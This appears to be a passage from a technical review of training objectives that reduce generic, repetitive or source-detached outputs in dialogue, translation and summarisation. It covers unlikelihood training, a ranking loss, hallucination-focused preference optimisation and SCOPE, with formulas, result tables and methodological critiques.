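Unlikelihood training, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes as an addition to maximum likelihood, lowers the probability of tokens that the model should avoid. With C_t for the set of unwanted tokens at step t, the extra loss is

−Σ_(c ∈ C_t) log(1 − P(c | y_<t, x))

In unlikelihood training, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3. The unwanted tokens are usually ones that already occur in the prefix, so the penalty discourages repetition. A fluent sentence unrelated to the input may repeat nothing, in which case it wouldn't be penalised. Penalising that sentence's words wouldn't work well either, because many of them would also belong in a correct output.

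A ranking loss avoids this difficulty by comparing whole outputs. Wu and colleagues designed theirs against universal replies such as "I don't know". For each message x with its real reply y, they drew random replies y⁻ from the training data and minimised

−log P(y|x) + λ max(0, log P(y⁻|x) − log P(y|x) + γ)

The second term is zero if the real reply's log-probability exceeds the random one's by at least γ, which is set to 0.18. Otherwise, training pushes the two apart. Training often pushes against stock replies because they are common in the data, and so are often drawn as the random reply, and because the model gives them a high probability after almost any message.

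They trained on about six million exchanges from a Chinese social network and used a beam of 10. Three annotators rated ten replies to each of 100 messages:

| Method | Irrelevant or not fluent | Acceptable, including stock replies | Relevant and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary training, Li and colleagues' correction | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% |
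| Ranking loss | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% |
| Ranking loss and correction | 47.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that stock replies come from training, not from the search. The ranking loss helped more than the correction at decoding time, but the correction was tested with a beam of 10, which may have been too small. Li and colleagues had used a beam of 200 for their reranking. Nearly half the replies were still unusable after the new training. The share of unusable replies fell slightly, but that category includes both irrelevant and ungrammatical replies, so the drop doesn't show that fewer replies were unrelated to the input.

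A reasonably good model can also easily score the reference above random replies. Wiseman and Rush, whose 2016 work Wu and colleagues discuss, instead ran beam search during training and used a margin loss to keep the reference on the beam. This trains the model against the wrong outputs that its own search finds.

### Preference pairs from detached translations

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, also used a model's own failures. Their starting point was ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2 that had already had preference training for general quality. They built the training pairs as follows:

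1. Translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages, with a beam of 5.
2. Score how closely each translation matches its source in meaning, using an automatic measure called BLASER 2.0-QE, and keep those with very low scores as rejected translations.
3. Sample 40 new translations of each of these sources from the same model, leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.02.
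4. Use a second measure, LaBSE, to pick the sample closest in meaning to the source. If it passes the BLASER test, it becomes the preferred translation.

Native speakers checked two sets of flagged translations and found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. Some of the rest were just free translations. For example, the detector flagged a German translation that roughly means a woman had manoeuvred herself into a tight spot, where the English source said she "was backed into a corner".

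On a development set, the third and fourth steps produced an acceptable translation for 99.6% of the sources that beam search had failed on. MBR with a simple character-matching measure, which doesn't use the source, did so for 97.1%. So for most of these sentences, the model's samples agreed on an acceptable translation even though beam search returned a detached output. Repeating beam search with parts of the network randomly switched off fixed only 67%, though Tang and colleagues suspect the rate was low because Llama 2 had not been trained with that technique.

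The training objective, contrastive preference optimisation, has two parts. With y_p for the preferred translation and y_d for the rejected one, it is

−log P(y_p|x) − log σ(β log [P(y_p|x) / P(y_d|x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. The first part is the ordinary loss on the preferred translation. The second is 0.69 when both translations are equally probable, 0.31 when the preferred one's log-probability is higher by 10, and 1.31 when it is lower by 10. It compares total probabilities, so it also covers the tokens after the point where the two translations diverge, which ordinary training never compares. Tang and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality, which helped slightly.

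They tested the result on about 473,000 other news sentences, again with a beam of 5. The last column mixes in the pairs that ALMA's developers had used for general quality:

| English to | Detached, before | Detached, new pairs only | Detached, both kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 179 | 5 | 4 |
| German | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 37 | 35 |
| Russian | 196 | 2 | 0 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 74 | 80 |

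The average rate fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. With the new pairs alone, translation quality dropped from 81.8 to 80.8 on an average of three COMET measures. Mixing in the general pairs raised it to 81.6.

The improvement carried over to three languages that were not in the new pairs. The rate fell from 0.164% to 0.007% for Spanish, from 0.256% to 0.007% for Italian and from 0.399% to 0.077% for French, while average COMET barely changed (83.3 against 83.2). This suggests that the model learned something more general than which specific sentences to avoid.

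Training only on the preferred translations, without the comparison, reduced the average rate only to 0.078% and raised it for Czech, German and Icelandic. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the rejected translations less probable. But training on the comparison without the ordinary loss was unstable, and the resulting model produced 83,836 detached translations into Russian.

The same detector selected the training pairs and scored the results, so some of the improvement could be overfitting to it. A separate check that counts repeated phrases showed a 92% drop. Between 58% and 86% of the original failures, depending on the language, were repetitive. Failed translations were also more than five times as long as the others on average, which a bias towards short outputs can't explain. The figures imply that about 600 of the original failures were not repetitive, compared with at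 most 120 after training, so fluent outputs unrelated to the input probably became much rarer too.

Over 60% of the failures after training on whole outputs were new, occurring on sentences that the original model had translated acceptably. The test also used the same kind of news text as the training pairs, where detached outputs were already rare, so it doesn't show what would happen on unfamiliar text, where they are much more common.

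### Preferring grounded outputs

In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) constructed the rejected outputs instead of searching for real failures in summarisation and in describing tables in words. They first fine-tuned a language model on half of the training data. For each source in the other half, they then generated a rejected output by sampling each token with probability α from the original language model, which could not see the source, and otherwise from the fine-tuned model, which could.

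This resembles the early-mistakes explanation, since the fine-tuned model has to continue from tokens that have no basis in the source. For a table about a governor of South Carolina, the output included a false claim about how he was elected when α was 0.1, and was a sentence about a Japanese astronomer when α was 0.8.

Training then used direct preference optimisation, with y for the reference and y⁻ for the mixed output:

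−log σ(β log [P(y|x) / P_0(y|x)] − β log [P(y⁻|x) / P_0(y⁻|x)])

P_0 is the fine-tuned model before this stage. The loss falls as the reference gains probability relative to the mixed output, with each measured against its probability under P_0.

The best values of α were between 0.4 and 0.6. With less noise, the rejected outputs were so similar to good ones that training lowered the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself. With more noise, the model could already distinguish the two and learned little. SCOPE therefore works mainly by training a model to avoid plausible but unsupported details, and the completely unrelated outputs were the least useful examples.

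Duong and colleagues compared SCOPE with PMI decoding, which subtracts the probability of common text when the model is uncertain. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary:

| Method | Chat conversations | XSum | Medical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7 | 56.3 | 46.9 |
| PMI decoding | 81.0 | 56.3 | 48.0 |
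| Context-aware decoding | 81.7 | 57.6 | 52.7 |
| SCOPE | 83.7 | 65.1 | 58.2 |

When GPT-4 judged faithfulness on XSum, it rated PMI decoding above ordinary fine-tuning in 24% of cases and below it in 23%. It rated SCOPE above ordinary fine-tuning in 61% of cases and below it in 36%. On 125 table descriptions, human annotators preferred SCOPE in 40% of cases and ordinary fine-tuning in 15%.

PMI decoding had so little effect partly because it was applied so weakly. Duong and colleagues tuned its strength, λ, for faithfulness, and the best values were only 0.05 to 0.20. On one set of tables, GPT-4 rated 94% of its outputs as no different from ordinary ones. The two methods are related, since SCOPE gets its ungrounded tokens from a model that isn't given the source, much like the language model whose scores PMI decoding subtracts. But SCOPE applies the correction during training, where it can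 affect every later prediction.

Some of SCOPE's gain on XSum came from copying. Its summaries tended to quote the article directly, and their ROUGE-L overlap with the human-written summaries fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Duong and colleagues don't state which decoder produced the outputs they evaluated.

### What a wider beam would test

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Duong and colleagues tried wider beams after training, and Wu and colleagues report only a beam of 10. A lower failure rate at one beam size doesn't show that the mode has improved. Tang and colleagues' rejected translations all came from a beam of 5, so training lowered the probability of the bad outputs that this beam could find. An unrelated sentence that only a wider beam would find could not be among them, and might still be more probable than any correct translation.

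The missing experiment is simple but slow. It would measure how often a model given unfamiliar text produces output unrelated to it, using beams of 1, 5, 50 and more, before and after preference training. It would also run exact search on the shorter sentences. If training had fixed the most probable outputs, the rate would stay level as the beam grew. The oversmoothing loss achieved something similar, but only for output length.
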